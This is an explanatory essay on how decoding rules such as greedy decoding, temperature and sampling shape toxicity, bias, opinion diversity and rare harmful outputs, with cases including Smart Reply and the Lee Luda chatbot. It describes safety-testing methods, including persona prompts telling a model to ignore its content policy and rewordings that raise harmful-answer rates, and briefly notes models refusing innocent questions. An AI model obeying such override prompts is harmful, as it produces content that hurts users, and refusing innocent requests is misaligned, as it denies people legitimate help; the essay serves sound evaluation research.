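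This happens because each added token lowers the probability of the whole translation. If a model gives each of 20 tokens an 80% chance, the translation has a probability of 1.2%, so an empty translation with a probability of 2% is more probable. Greedy decoding never returned an empty translation, but only because it missed the mode for 73.6% of the sentences. Its translations scored 29.3 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations that runs from 0 to 100, while the exact modes scored 2.1.

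Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, repeated the exercise with larger models and 1,000 instructions. The mode was empty for 70.7% of instructions with LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, and for 16% and 7.7% with two versions that were. Empty replies are useless but can't be toxic, and LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single correct answer.

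### The most probable text and a typical one

A biased coin shows why a model's most probable text can look so unlike what it normally writes. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. But that sequence has a probability of only 0.003%, so almost every run contains some tails. It is about 3.5 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with ten tails, but there are about 17 trillion of those, and together they have a probability of 13%.

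If heads stands for a polite word and tails for a rude one, a typical text of 100 words contains about ten rude words, while the most probable text contains none. If each word instead has a 60% chance of being rude, a typical text contains about 60 rude words and the most probable one contains 100. In both cases, choosing the most probable text makes every word the more likely kind. Real words depend on the words before them, which complicates the arithmetic, but whether the most probable text is more or less rude than a typical one still depends on which kind of word is more likely.

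Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, object to judging a model by its mode, the single most probable output. They drew 1,000 random translations of each sentence from several models. Even for sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations covered on average only 16.4% to 57.8% of the total probability, depending on the languages. They argue that the mode is "essentially arbitrary" when probability is spread so thinly. Random samples were also closer to human translations in length and word choice than beam search outputs were.

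The objection applies equally to toxicity. A tester who runs a model only at temperature zero could miss a fair amount of rudeness that users would see at temperature 1.

### Toxicity under different decoding methods

*Leashing the Inner Demons* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2022) compared decoding methods using GPT-2 Large and CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model. Each model continued 5,000 story prompts, such as "Write a happy story about a dog", and 5,000 highly toxic sentence openings. The Perspective API, an automated tool, then scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic.

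On the story prompts, lower temperatures gave less toxic text. With nucleus sampling, toxicity stayed flat until the threshold p reached 0.9 for GPT-2 and 0.8 for CTRL, which suggests that most toxic words were in the least likely 10% to 20% of the distribution. Xu and colleagues also report that toxicity rose with k in top-k sampling, but the effect was hard to see over the usual range, where GPT-2's average toxicity score was 0.216 at k = 10, 0.206 at k = 20 and 0.209 at k = 40.

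On the toxic openings, the trends reversed. GPT-2's score fell from 0.492 at k = 10 to 0.470 at k = 40, so allowing less likely words made the text slightly less toxic. Beam search made the text considerably more toxic, especially with a wide beam. The loops that Holtzman and colleagues found may contribute, since each repetition of an insult makes the next one more probable.

All the decoding methods produced more toxic text than GPT-2's training data, whose toxicity averaged 0.133. Xu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 spreading probability more evenly than the data does, which makes sampling more likely to pick rare toxic words. That is plausible, but some of the gap may come from the prompts, because stories and web pages are different kinds of text.

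Human raters found only small differences in offensiveness. In *Estimating Subjective Crowd-Evaluations as an Additional Objective to Improve Natural Language Generation* (2021), they judged replies from DialoGPT, a conversational model. They rated top-k replies the least offensive, though only slightly less offensive than greedy ones. There were only 30 greedy replies, so the order could easily be due to chance.

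The Perspective API relies heavily on swearwords and slurs, and it overestimates toxicity in text that mentions minorities. It also doesn't measure political positions, so these comparisons provide little evidence about whether decoding makes text more politically extreme.

### The effect of the prompt

The toxic openings came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers split 100,000 sentences from the web in half and had five models complete each first half 25 times using nucleus sampling. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion for 88% of the toxic openings and 48% of the non-toxic ones. The much larger GPT-3 did so for 87% and 50%.

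These percentages describe the worst of 25 attempts. They imply that a single attempt is toxic, on average, at least 8.1% of the time after toxic openings and at least 2.6% of the time after non-toxic ones. These are only lower bounds, so they don't show how often the most probable completion of a toxic opening is toxic.

In the original sentences, toxic first halves tended to have slightly less toxic second halves (a correlation of −0.08), because the toxicity was usually confined to one half. The models were therefore not simply copying the pattern of those sentences.

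Some harmless openings also led every model to produce toxic text. These tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". After such an opening, the most probable next word may well be a swearword, and greedy decoding would select it every time.

For a chatbot, the prompt includes the operator's instructions. *DecodingTrust* (2023) tested the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, again with 25 completions per prompt. With instructions describing a helpful assistant, GPT-4 produced at least one toxic completion for 0.3% of harmless prompts. With instructions to ignore OpenAI's content policy and text encouraging rude language, it did so for 100%. Other instructions gave the model a hostile persona, such as a "Disrespectful and Offensive Bot".

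*DecodingTrust* also compared greedy decoding with sampling on 1,200 toxic openings, using four prompt templates. It calls the sampling method top-p but sets p to 1, which excludes no tokens. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| Template | GPT-3.5, greedy | GPT-3.5, sampling | GPT-4, greedy | GPT-4, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
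| 3 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Greedy decoding scored higher in six of the eight cases, but never by more than 0.03. Changing the template moved GPT-4's score from 0.17 to 0.88. The differences between decoding methods may be small because chat training concentrates probability on a few replies, so sampling mostly returns the top choice. If a persona already makes an insult 98% likely, greedy decoding can add only two percentage points. Both models are several generations old, and the relative effects of decoding and template could be different in current ones.

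### Stock phrases

A toxic reply can be the most probable one even when most replies are polite. Suppose a chatbot's randomly sampled reply is "Get lost" 30% of the time and otherwise one of ten equally likely polite replies. Each polite reply has a probability of 7%, so "Get lost" is the most probable reply, although 70% of samples are polite. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, might still avoid the insult, because several polite replies may begin with the same token and together make it more probable than the first token of "Get lost".

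Yoshida and colleagues show that a tiny share of bad training data can make a bad text the most probable output. Suppose a scientific paper has $2^{100}$ equally good abstracts, but a share $\epsilon$ of the training examples contains one of ten bad texts instead. A perfectly trained model gives each good abstract a probability of $(1-\epsilon)/2^{100}$ and each bad text a probability of $\epsilon/10$. The bad texts become the most probable once $\epsilon$ exceeds about $8 \times 10^{-30}$, a share so small that random sampling would almost never produce one.

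Choosing the most probable text has the opposite effect on errors that take many forms. In another example from the same paper, each word of a 100-word story has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Nearly every sample then contains mistakes, but the most probable story has none. By the same reasoning, argmax selection is riskier than sampling when toxicity comes in a few fixed slogans, but safer when it comes in many variations.

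### Refusals in recent models

Stock phrases can also make the most probable reply safer. Chatbots often decline harmful requests with the same few openings, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) uses a list of them, including "I'm sorry", to preserve refusals at high temperatures. Suppose one such opening has a probability of 80%, and twenty openings that lead to a harmful answer have 1% each. The chatbot then refuses every time at temperature zero, 99.7% of the time at 0.5, 80% at 1 and 48% at 1.5.

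Several recent studies measure how often models answer harmful requests, which is different from toxicity because instructions for committing a crime can be polite. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), attempts to get harmful answers from two safety-trained models generally succeeded more often as temperature, p or k rose. Temperature had the largest effect, and on the harder set of attacks the success rate rose sharply at temperatures above 0.8.

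*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 in fine-tuned models. The Llama-based models were always more harmful on average at 0.7, but temperature had no discernible effect on the Mistral-based models.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, found an exception. Four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading models, answered 876 harmful requests five times at each of four temperatures. Their decisions became less consistent as the temperature rose. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose five answers differed in how far they complied rose from 5.1% at temperature zero to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet full compliance across the models was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%.

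Larsen suggests that some high-temperature answers were too incoherent to count as help. The coin example offers another possible explanation. If a model is more likely to comply with a request than refuse, argmax selection makes compliance the regular answer, while sampling produces some refusals. This could matter for requests for copyrighted text, where Larsen found an average compliance rate of 45.9%, far above the overall rate.

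## What does greedy decoding do to minority and rare answers?

Argmax selection always returns the most probable answer, so it removes every other answer, however common. Suppose a chatbot would say "yes" to a question 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. With greedy decoding, it says "yes" every time. Lowering the temperature has the same effect more gradually. The share of "yes" answers is 60% at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, 84% at 0.25 and 98% at 0.1.

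When greedy decoding returns only the most common answer, it hides from users a view that 40% of sampled answers would have expressed, and from testers a harmful answer that turns up once in 10,000 samples.

### Bias amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured the loss of minority answers in a system that labels photographs. For each photograph, the system picked the highest-scoring combination of an activity, such as cooking, and the people and objects involved. Men were the cooks in 33% of the cooking photographs used for training, but in 16% of the system's predictions. Zhao and colleagues call this bias amplification, and measure it as the rise in the share of whichever gender was already more common, in this case women, from 67% to 84%.

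The average rise was 5.0 percentage points across 212 activities, and 7.2 points for activities where one gender already had a share above 70%. Men's share of people "serving" fell from 40% to 12%, and their share of people "tuning" something rose from 88% to 100%. But fewer than half of the activities showed any amplification.

A system can amplify bias in this way even if all its probabilities are correct. Suppose it can identify the cook's gender in half of the photographs. In the unclear half, it assigns a 67% probability to each cook being a woman, because 67% of cooks are women. Argmax selection then labels every unclear cook a woman, so men make up 33% of the clear half and none of the unclear half, or 16.5% overall. Sampling labels with 67/33 odds would keep men at 33%, but only 56% of the labels in the unclear half would be correct, compared with 67% for argmax. If the system could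 identify the cook's gender in every photograph, neither method would amplify the bias.

Jia, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Gender Bias Amplification in Distribution by Posterior Regularization*, separated the two causes on the same photographs. Amplification averaged 3.2 points in the model's probabilities and 9.7 points in its top predictions. When they adjusted the probabilities to remove almost all of the amplification there, 6.7 points remained in the top predictions, so roughly two-thirds of the total came from having to pick one answer. Jia and colleagues suspect the rest arose because the model had become overconfident in training, but they didn't test this.

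Translation shows a similar pattern. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) looked at German sentences whose human translations contained "she". Sampling got the pronoun right 35% of the time, and beam search 4%. The gap also reflects a difference in training, because they trained the beam search model for much less time so that both systems had the same BLEU score. But with fully trained models, beam search and low temperatures still favoured the more common gender. This was male in translations into English and female in translations into German, where "sie" is very common because it can mean "she", "they" or "you".

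### Narrow opinions in tuned models

A chatbot starts as a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Developers then tune it on example answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Tuning can narrow the range of answers so much that little variety is left for greedy decoding to remove.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) gave survey questions to several models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which typically put a probability above 0.99 on one option. Its answers matched the most common views among liberals and moderates, and they expressed approval of Joe Biden 99% of the time. When one option is this probable, sampling at temperature 1 gives nearly the same result as greedy decoding.

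Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, had models answer questions from the World Values Survey as if they were particular respondents in twelve countries. The study divides the standard deviation of the models' answers by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the same spread. With greedy decoding, the base model Llama 3.1 70B had a ratio of 1.22. The first stage of tuning, which trained the model on example answers, cut the ratio to 0.59, and later stages hardly changed it.

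Ziaei also tuned a version of this model on the survey itself. It became the most accurate model in the study, but its ratio fell to 0.50 overall and to 0.11 for Nigeria. Raising its temperature from 0 to 1 changed only 3.7% of its answers and raised the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. The same temperature change raised a smaller model's ratio from 0.62 to 0.65. Almost all of the narrowing was therefore already in the models' probabilities, though Ziaei didn't test temperatures above 1.

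The way researchers measure accuracy favours this narrowing. Giving every respondent the most common answer in their country would erase all disagreement within each country, yet it would match 63.2% of the real answers, compared with 57.9% for the best model.

Tuning doesn't always reduce diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the text they should imitate, and that training on examples can correct both this and mode collapse, the tendency to keep giving the same few answers.

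### Typicality bias

Ratings can cause mode collapse if people prefer familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias and model a rating as

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of reply $y$, $p_{\text{base}}$ is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the bias. The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of replies that raters had judged equally correct. In these pairs, the more probable reply tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, with an α of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another.

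Tuning usually maximises the average rating minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the base model. The solution is

$$p_{\text{tuned}}(y) \propto p_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta} \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{true}}(y)}{\beta}\right)$$

If several replies are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. Tuning then raises the base model's probabilities to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$, so sampling from the tuned model at temperature 1 has the same effect as sampling from the base model at the lower temperature $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A 60/40 split becomes 69/31 if α equals β, and 92/8 if α is five times β.

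This explains how a small preference for familiar answers could nearly eliminate the others, but it's probably only a partial explanation. In Ziaei's study, most of the narrowing happened when the model learned from example answers, before any training on ratings. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) also found that this stage moved models furthest towards the answers other models give.

### The same answers from different models

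If every chatbot always gave its most likely answer, switching between chatbots would add variety only when those answers differed, and they often don't. Parikh asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, such as trees and tools, usually eight times per model at temperature 1. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. When asked to pick a word, the models answered "serendipity" 46% of the time.

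The models' favourite word was the most common candidate in written English for only 14 of the 96 prompts. Favourites averaged 63% of answers, compared with the 12% expected if the models had chosen words in proportion to how often they appear in text. People's answers were less concentrated than the models' in 18 of the 20 categories where Parikh could compare them.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied longer answers. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times per model, at temperature 1 with top-p sampling. They used a language model's numerical representations of the texts to score how similar the answers were in meaning. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82.

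Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how high two answers with different ideas would score. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of such pairs also scored above 0.8, because they answered the same request. The pairs in the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Parikh's one-word answers avoid this problem, since two words either match or don't.

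Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and many rarer images. Some answers offered several metaphors. Greedy decoding would remove most of this variety. In Parikh's census, Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave the most unusual answers, and 32% of its answers came from no other model. When Parikh switched it to greedy decoding, its answers became about four times as typical of the other models.

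Anyone who samples enough can still get the rare answers. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 models and found that they could write original poems but usually didn't. For especially unusual requests, the variety of their poems approached that of human poets.

### One-sided answers and extreme answers

Always giving the majority answer can make a chatbot one-sided without making it extreme. The table shows three invented sets of opinions on the political scale from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). Extremity is again the average distance from zero.

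| Opinions in the pool | Average position, sampling | Average position, argmax | Average distance, sampling | Average distance, argmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% at −1, 40% at +1 | −0.2 | −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 40% at 0, 25% at −1, 15% at +1, 10% at each end | −0.1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 35% at +2, 25% at 0, 20% at −1, 20% at −2 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.0 |

In the first row, argmax selection stops the chatbot from ever giving the moderate right's answer, but every answer it gives is as moderate as before. In the second row, argmax selection makes the chatbot blander. It makes the chatbot more extreme only in the third row, because the largest single group there is on the far right, even though 65% of people disagree with that group.

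The 99% approval of Joe Biden resembles the first row. Approving of a president is an ordinary opinion, but the model rarely gave any other answer. A single response would look normal, but a researcher who used the model to simulate an electorate would be badly misled. "Oak" and "serendipity" are likewise ordinary answers.

### Rare answers over many draws

Sampling lets minority answers through, but it also lets through answers that nobody wants. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability $q$, the risk over $k$ independent answers follows the same formula as the risk of an insult among several drafts:

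$$\text{chance of at least one harmful answer} = 1-(1-q)^k$$

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1.0% | 63% |

If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that answers a million requests a day produces one harmful answer a day on average. Some days have several and others have none, so the chance of at least one on a given day is 63%.

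The formula doesn't apply to greedy decoding, which gives the same answer to the same request. A million identical requests therefore produce either no harmful answers or a million.

In practice, temperature zero isn't perfectly repeatable. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues explain in *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) that rounding differs slightly with the order in which a computer adds numbers, and that this order can depend on which other users' requests the server is processing. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.500 and 0.499, a rounding difference can swap their ranking and change the rest of the answer. But this matters only when two tokens are nearly tied, so repeated runs at temperature zero are a poor way to look for rare answers.

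### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. For each request, they generated one greedy answer and 10,000 samples at temperature 1, and used an automated judge to decide which answers were harmful. The table shows the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer.

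| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6-fold |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46-fold |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40-fold |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27-fold |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60-fold |

The two models that tied at 1.6% were ten percentage points apart after 10,000 samples, so a greedy test can also fail to show which of two models is safer.

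The increases are large partly because each request got one greedy answer but 10,000 sampled ones. They don't show that a single sampled answer is more likely to be harmful than a greedy one. With sampling, 17.9% of requests to Olmo produced at least one harmful answer, which could mean as few as 56 harmful answers out of 3.13 million, or 0.002%. Its greedy rate was 0.3%, but that was only one request out of 313. The true sampling rate could be well above 0.002%, so the table alone doesn't show which rule is safer per answer.

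The judge's mistakes also add up over so many answers. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, about 18% of requests would appear to have produced harm, which would account for Olmo's entire result. The same error rate would explain only a small part of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible. A human check of the flagged answers would be especially useful for the models with the lowest rates.

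### Small rates and large risks

*Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports a much more reassuring result from seven models, sampled at temperature 2.0 with methods that exclude the least likely tokens. For prompts that a model had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding, only 0.72% to 1.40% of the samples were harmful, depending on the model.

This is a rate per answer, while Angell and colleagues counted requests with at least one harmful answer among 10,000. If every prompt had a rate of 0.72%, the chance of at least one harmful answer would be 7% in ten samples and 51% in 100. At 1.40%, the chances would be 13% and 76%. A model that gives harmless answers about 99% of the time is therefore still likely to give a harmful one if people ask often enough.

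Real prompts differ in how often they produce harmful answers. Suppose 1% of prompts always produce harm and the rest never do. The average rate per answer is 1%, and the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer stays at 1% however many samples a tester takes. If instead every prompt has a 1% rate, the average is the same, but that share reaches 63% after 100 samples of each prompt. Testers therefore need to sample each prompt repeatedly to distinguish these cases.

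The two studies also used different prompts. Angell and colleagues tested only harmful requests, which the models mostly refused under greedy decoding. The figure of 0.72% to 1.40% leaves out prompts that the models had refused. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* reports that 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts produced at least one coherent answer other than a refusal in ten samples. Not all of these answers were harmful, since models sometimes refuse innocent questions.

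On average, about 8% of the individual samples for these prompts were not refusals, including some that were incoherent. If every prompt had that rate, 57% of them would have produced at least one non-refusal in ten samples. The observed share was lower for every model, which suggests that the non-refusals are concentrated in certain prompts, although the incoherent samples account for some of the gap.

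### Safety tests at temperature zero

A greedy test is appropriate if the finished product also uses greedy decoding, because it then checks the answer users will get, at least for the exact prompts tested. If the product samples, the greedy test covers only one of the many answers users could receive. Joshi and colleagues argue that such tests systematically underestimate rare failures, and results from Angell and colleagues support this for the models they tested.

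A greedy test can also overstate how often users of a product that samples its answers will encounter harm. This happens when the model's most probable answer to a request is harmful, as may have been the case in Larsen's tests.

The repeated-draw formula gives the number of samples a test needs. If a model responds harmfully to a request at rate $q$, the chance that $k$ samples are all harmless is $(1-q)^k$, which falls to 5% when $q$ is about $3/k$. A tester who finds no harm in $k$ samples can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about $3/k$. This limit is 0.3% for 1,000 samples and 0.03% for 10,000, which would still allow 300 harmful answers in a million.

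Drawing 10,000 samples for every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They sampled from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose 20% of the altered model's answers are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original is then 20% divided by 2,000, or one in 10,000. This let them estimate rates of about that size from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length before answering.

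Sampling one wording many times can still miss harmful answers that another wording would often produce. Angell and colleagues used another model to write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request, and found that rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Sampling the original wording 10,000 times would have had about a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, compared with 88% for ten samples of the worst rewording.

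## How do retrieval chatbots pick a reply?

A retrieval chatbot can only give replies that its developers have stored, so a tester could in principle find its worst possible reply before anyone uses it, by reading the stored replies instead of drawing 10,000 samples. How often users see that reply depends on how the chatbot scores the stored replies.

### Matching a message to a reply

*이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a set of slides on the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda, illustrates one method. When a user asks what to have for dinner, the chatbot compares the question with stored messages. A nearly identical question scores 0.9, "Wow, I'm really hungry" scores 0.6, and "Did you sleep well?" scores 0.01. The chatbot then returns the reply stored with the highest-scoring message, in this case a suggestion to have noodles.

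Other systems compare the message with the replies themselves. They use encoders, neural networks that turn a text into a list of numbers called a vector. Training adjusts the encoders until messages and their real replies have similar vectors. The stored replies don't change, so developers can compute their vectors in advance. When a message arrives, the chatbot encodes it, measures its similarity to every stored reply, and returns the most similar one. The chatbot toolkit Rasa includes a component of this kind, which also ranks the other replies.

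Google built a fast retrieval system for Smart Reply, a feature that suggests short answers to emails. In *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017) represent the email and each possible reply as vectors of 500 numbers. They score each pair with the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. When they mixed the real reply to an email with 99 random ones, their best model ranked the real one first 52% of the time.

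### Replies with long vectors

Suppose vectors have only two entries, the first for food and the second for work. "What's for dinner?" is (1, 0) and "How was work?" is (0, 1). The store holds three replies.

| Reply | Vector | Dot product, dinner | Dot product, work | Cosine, dinner | Cosine, work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pizza, I think." | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| "Busy, as usual." | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.99 |
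| "Who cares?" | (1.2, 1.2) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

With the dot product, "Who cares?" wins both times. The reason is that a dot product depends on the lengths of the vectors (their norms) as well as on the angle θ between them:

$$h_x \cdot h_y = \lVert h_x \rVert \, \lVert h_y \rVert \cos\theta$$

The length of the reply's vector affects the ranking, but the length of the message's vector doesn't, because it is the same for every candidate. The vector for "Who cares?" has a length of 1.70, and those for the other two replies have a length of 0.91. Dividing by the lengths leaves the cosine, which is highest for the sensible reply to each question.

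A reply with a long vector also scores lower when it is a bad match, because the dot product is negative when the angle exceeds 90 degrees. Its scores therefore vary more from message to message, like those of the provocative posts in the earlier example of unequal spread, and it comes first more often than its average score would suggest. These effects follow from the arithmetic, but finding out whether rude replies tend to have longer vectors than polite ones would require measurements on a real store.

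### Smart Reply and "I love you"

The first version of Smart Reply, which Google launched in November 2015, was designed to find the stored reply with the highest probability given the email (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, *Smart Reply*, 2016). According to Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), an early prototype tended to suggest "I love you" in response to almost anything. The phrase is very common in email, as are "Thanks" and "Sounds good", so the system fell back on it when its confidence was low.

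If a model can't identify what an email is about, it assigns each reply a probability close to that reply's share of all replies. Suppose "I love you" makes up 2% of replies and nothing else is more common. Argmax selection would then suggest it for every unclear email, while sampling would suggest it for about 2% of them. "I love you" isn't extreme, but argmax would amplify an insult in the same way if it were the most common reply.

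Google Research attributes the fix to a change in scoring that divided each reply's likelihood by a measure of how common the reply is in general. In its product announcement, also titled *Computer, respond to this email*, Google instead thanks employees for their feedback. *Who Wrote this?* (2022), a study of smart replies in the workplace, mentions filters on emotional statements. Google may well have done all three, but none of these changes replaced argmax selection with sampling.

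### Correcting for frequency

Dividing a reply's likelihood by its overall frequency and taking the logarithm gives the pointwise mutual information. This is the full-strength version (λ = 1) of the correction that Li and colleagues used against dull replies. At λ = 0.5 the correction divides by the square root of the frequency, and at λ = 0 it leaves the likelihood unchanged. The table applies the correction to the message "Is the report finished?", using invented figures. The last two columns omit the logarithm, which doesn't affect the ranking.

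| Reply | Probability after this message | Share of all replies | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks!" | 6% | 6% | 0.24 | 1 |
| "Yes, I'll send it tonight." | 4% | 0.2% | 0.89 | 20 |
| "Stop nagging me about that report." | 0.1% | 0.002% | 0.22 | 50 |

"Thanks!" ranks first by plain likelihood, the useful answer ranks first with half the correction, and the rude reply ranks first with the full correction. The rude reply rises to the top because people write it almost only after messages like this. "Who cares?" fits many conversations, so its ratio would be near 1 and it would rank low. The correction raises the scores of replies that are specific to the message, so it favours rude replies only when they are specific too.

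The ratio also favours replies simply because they are rare. In a sample of 10 million short email replies, Kannan and colleagues found that more than 40% occurred only once. Suppose a message appears 1,000 times in 10 million exchanges. A reply that occurs 500 times, including 100 times after this message, has a ratio of 2,000. A reply that occurs only once, after this message, has a ratio of 10,000. The one-off reply therefore scores higher than the well-attested one, which is another form of the optimizer's curse. Smart Reply largely avoided the problem by storing only frequent sentences.

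Google's next version needed a correction in the opposite direction. Henderson and colleagues trained their model to pick the real reply to an email from a batch that also contained replies to other emails. Common replies often appeared as wrong answers, so the model learned to score them lower. If "Thanks!" is the right answer 6% of the time and also makes up 6% of the wrong answers, its presence in the batch doesn't help the model identify the real reply. With enough data, the best score for this task is the fully corrected one, λ = 1, up to a constant for each email.

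The model favoured long and overly specific replies. For "Did you manage to print the document?", it suggested "It's printed" and "I have printed it". Henderson and colleagues then added α times the logarithm of the reply's general probability to the score, which amounts to lowering λ to 1 − α. The suggestions became "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't". The change raised the rate at which users clicked on suggestions from 67% to 88% of the older system's rate. Because only the score changed, this is good evidence that the score had caused the problem.

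### Three suggestions instead of one

Smart Reply is also a rare test of the selection rule itself. Kannan and colleagues' model strongly favoured positive replies, so the three highest-scoring answers to an invitation were often three ways of accepting it. Google added a step that skips any suggestion with the same meaning as a higher-ranked one. If the list still has a positive reply but no negative one, the step replaces the third suggestion with the highest-scoring negative reply.

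Switching this step off and showing the three top scorers reduced clicks by about 7.5%. The store and the score were the same in both conditions, so the difference came from the selection rule. Taking the top scorers had removed the minority answer, as greedy decoding does. The experiment did not measure toxicity.

### What the store allows

Kannan and colleagues knew that a likely reply could be unsuitable, such as "thanks hon!" or "Leave me alone". They built a list of permitted replies rather than rely on a list of banned words, because people can phrase an offensive statement in too many ways. They started from a few million frequent sentences, sorted them by meaning into groups such as thanks and apologies, and had human raters check whether the top replies in each group belonged there. If "Leave me alone" isn't on the list, selecting the highest-scoring reply can't return it, however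 well it matches the email.

If the store does contain an insult, its share of the store doesn't reliably predict how often users will see it. Suppose 200 of 100 million stored replies are about some minority, and 120 of them are hostile. A random draw from the whole store would return one of the hostile replies 0.00012% of the time. But a user who mentions that minority gets a reply on the subject, and a random draw from those 200 would be hostile 60% of the time. Argmax selection always returns the same reply to the same message, so a given message gets a hostile reply either 0% or 100% of the time.

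Most of the increase in this example, from 0.00012% to 60%, comes from matching replies to the subject, which any usable chatbot has to do. Argmax causes only the rest of the increase. Across many different messages about the minority, argmax would still pick a hostile reply about 60% of the time if hostile and friendly replies matched equally well, and more often if the hostile ones matched better.

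### Lee Luda

In December 2020, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot that played a 20-year-old student. It attracted more than 750,000 users in under a month. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021) reports that Luda responded to the word "lesbian" with "I really hate them, they look disgusting". Scatter Lab suspended the service in January 2021 and apologised for what it called "discriminatory remarks against minorities" (The Next Web, 2021).

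South Korea's privacy regulator investigated where the replies came from, and Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* summarises its findings. Scatter Lab had trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, a messaging app. It had obtained them through two other apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' chats. The chatbot selected its replies from a database of about 100 million messages from women in their twenties. The regulator fined the company 103.3 million won (about $92,900) for privacy violations.

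Kim (2021), in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data*, reports that the chatbot gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers, so the store evidently contained data that no one should have been able to retrieve. The store is also too large to check by hand, since one person reading a message every five seconds would need about 70 working years to finish.

Scatter Lab used some safeguards. According to Yoon, who studied the system at Hanyang University, the company removed duplicates, low-quality replies and replies that didn't suit the character. It had also blocked certain keywords, but its chief executive, Kim Jong-yoon, conceded that keyword filters can't prevent every inappropriate conversation. Google's engineers gave much the same reason for building a list of permitted replies.

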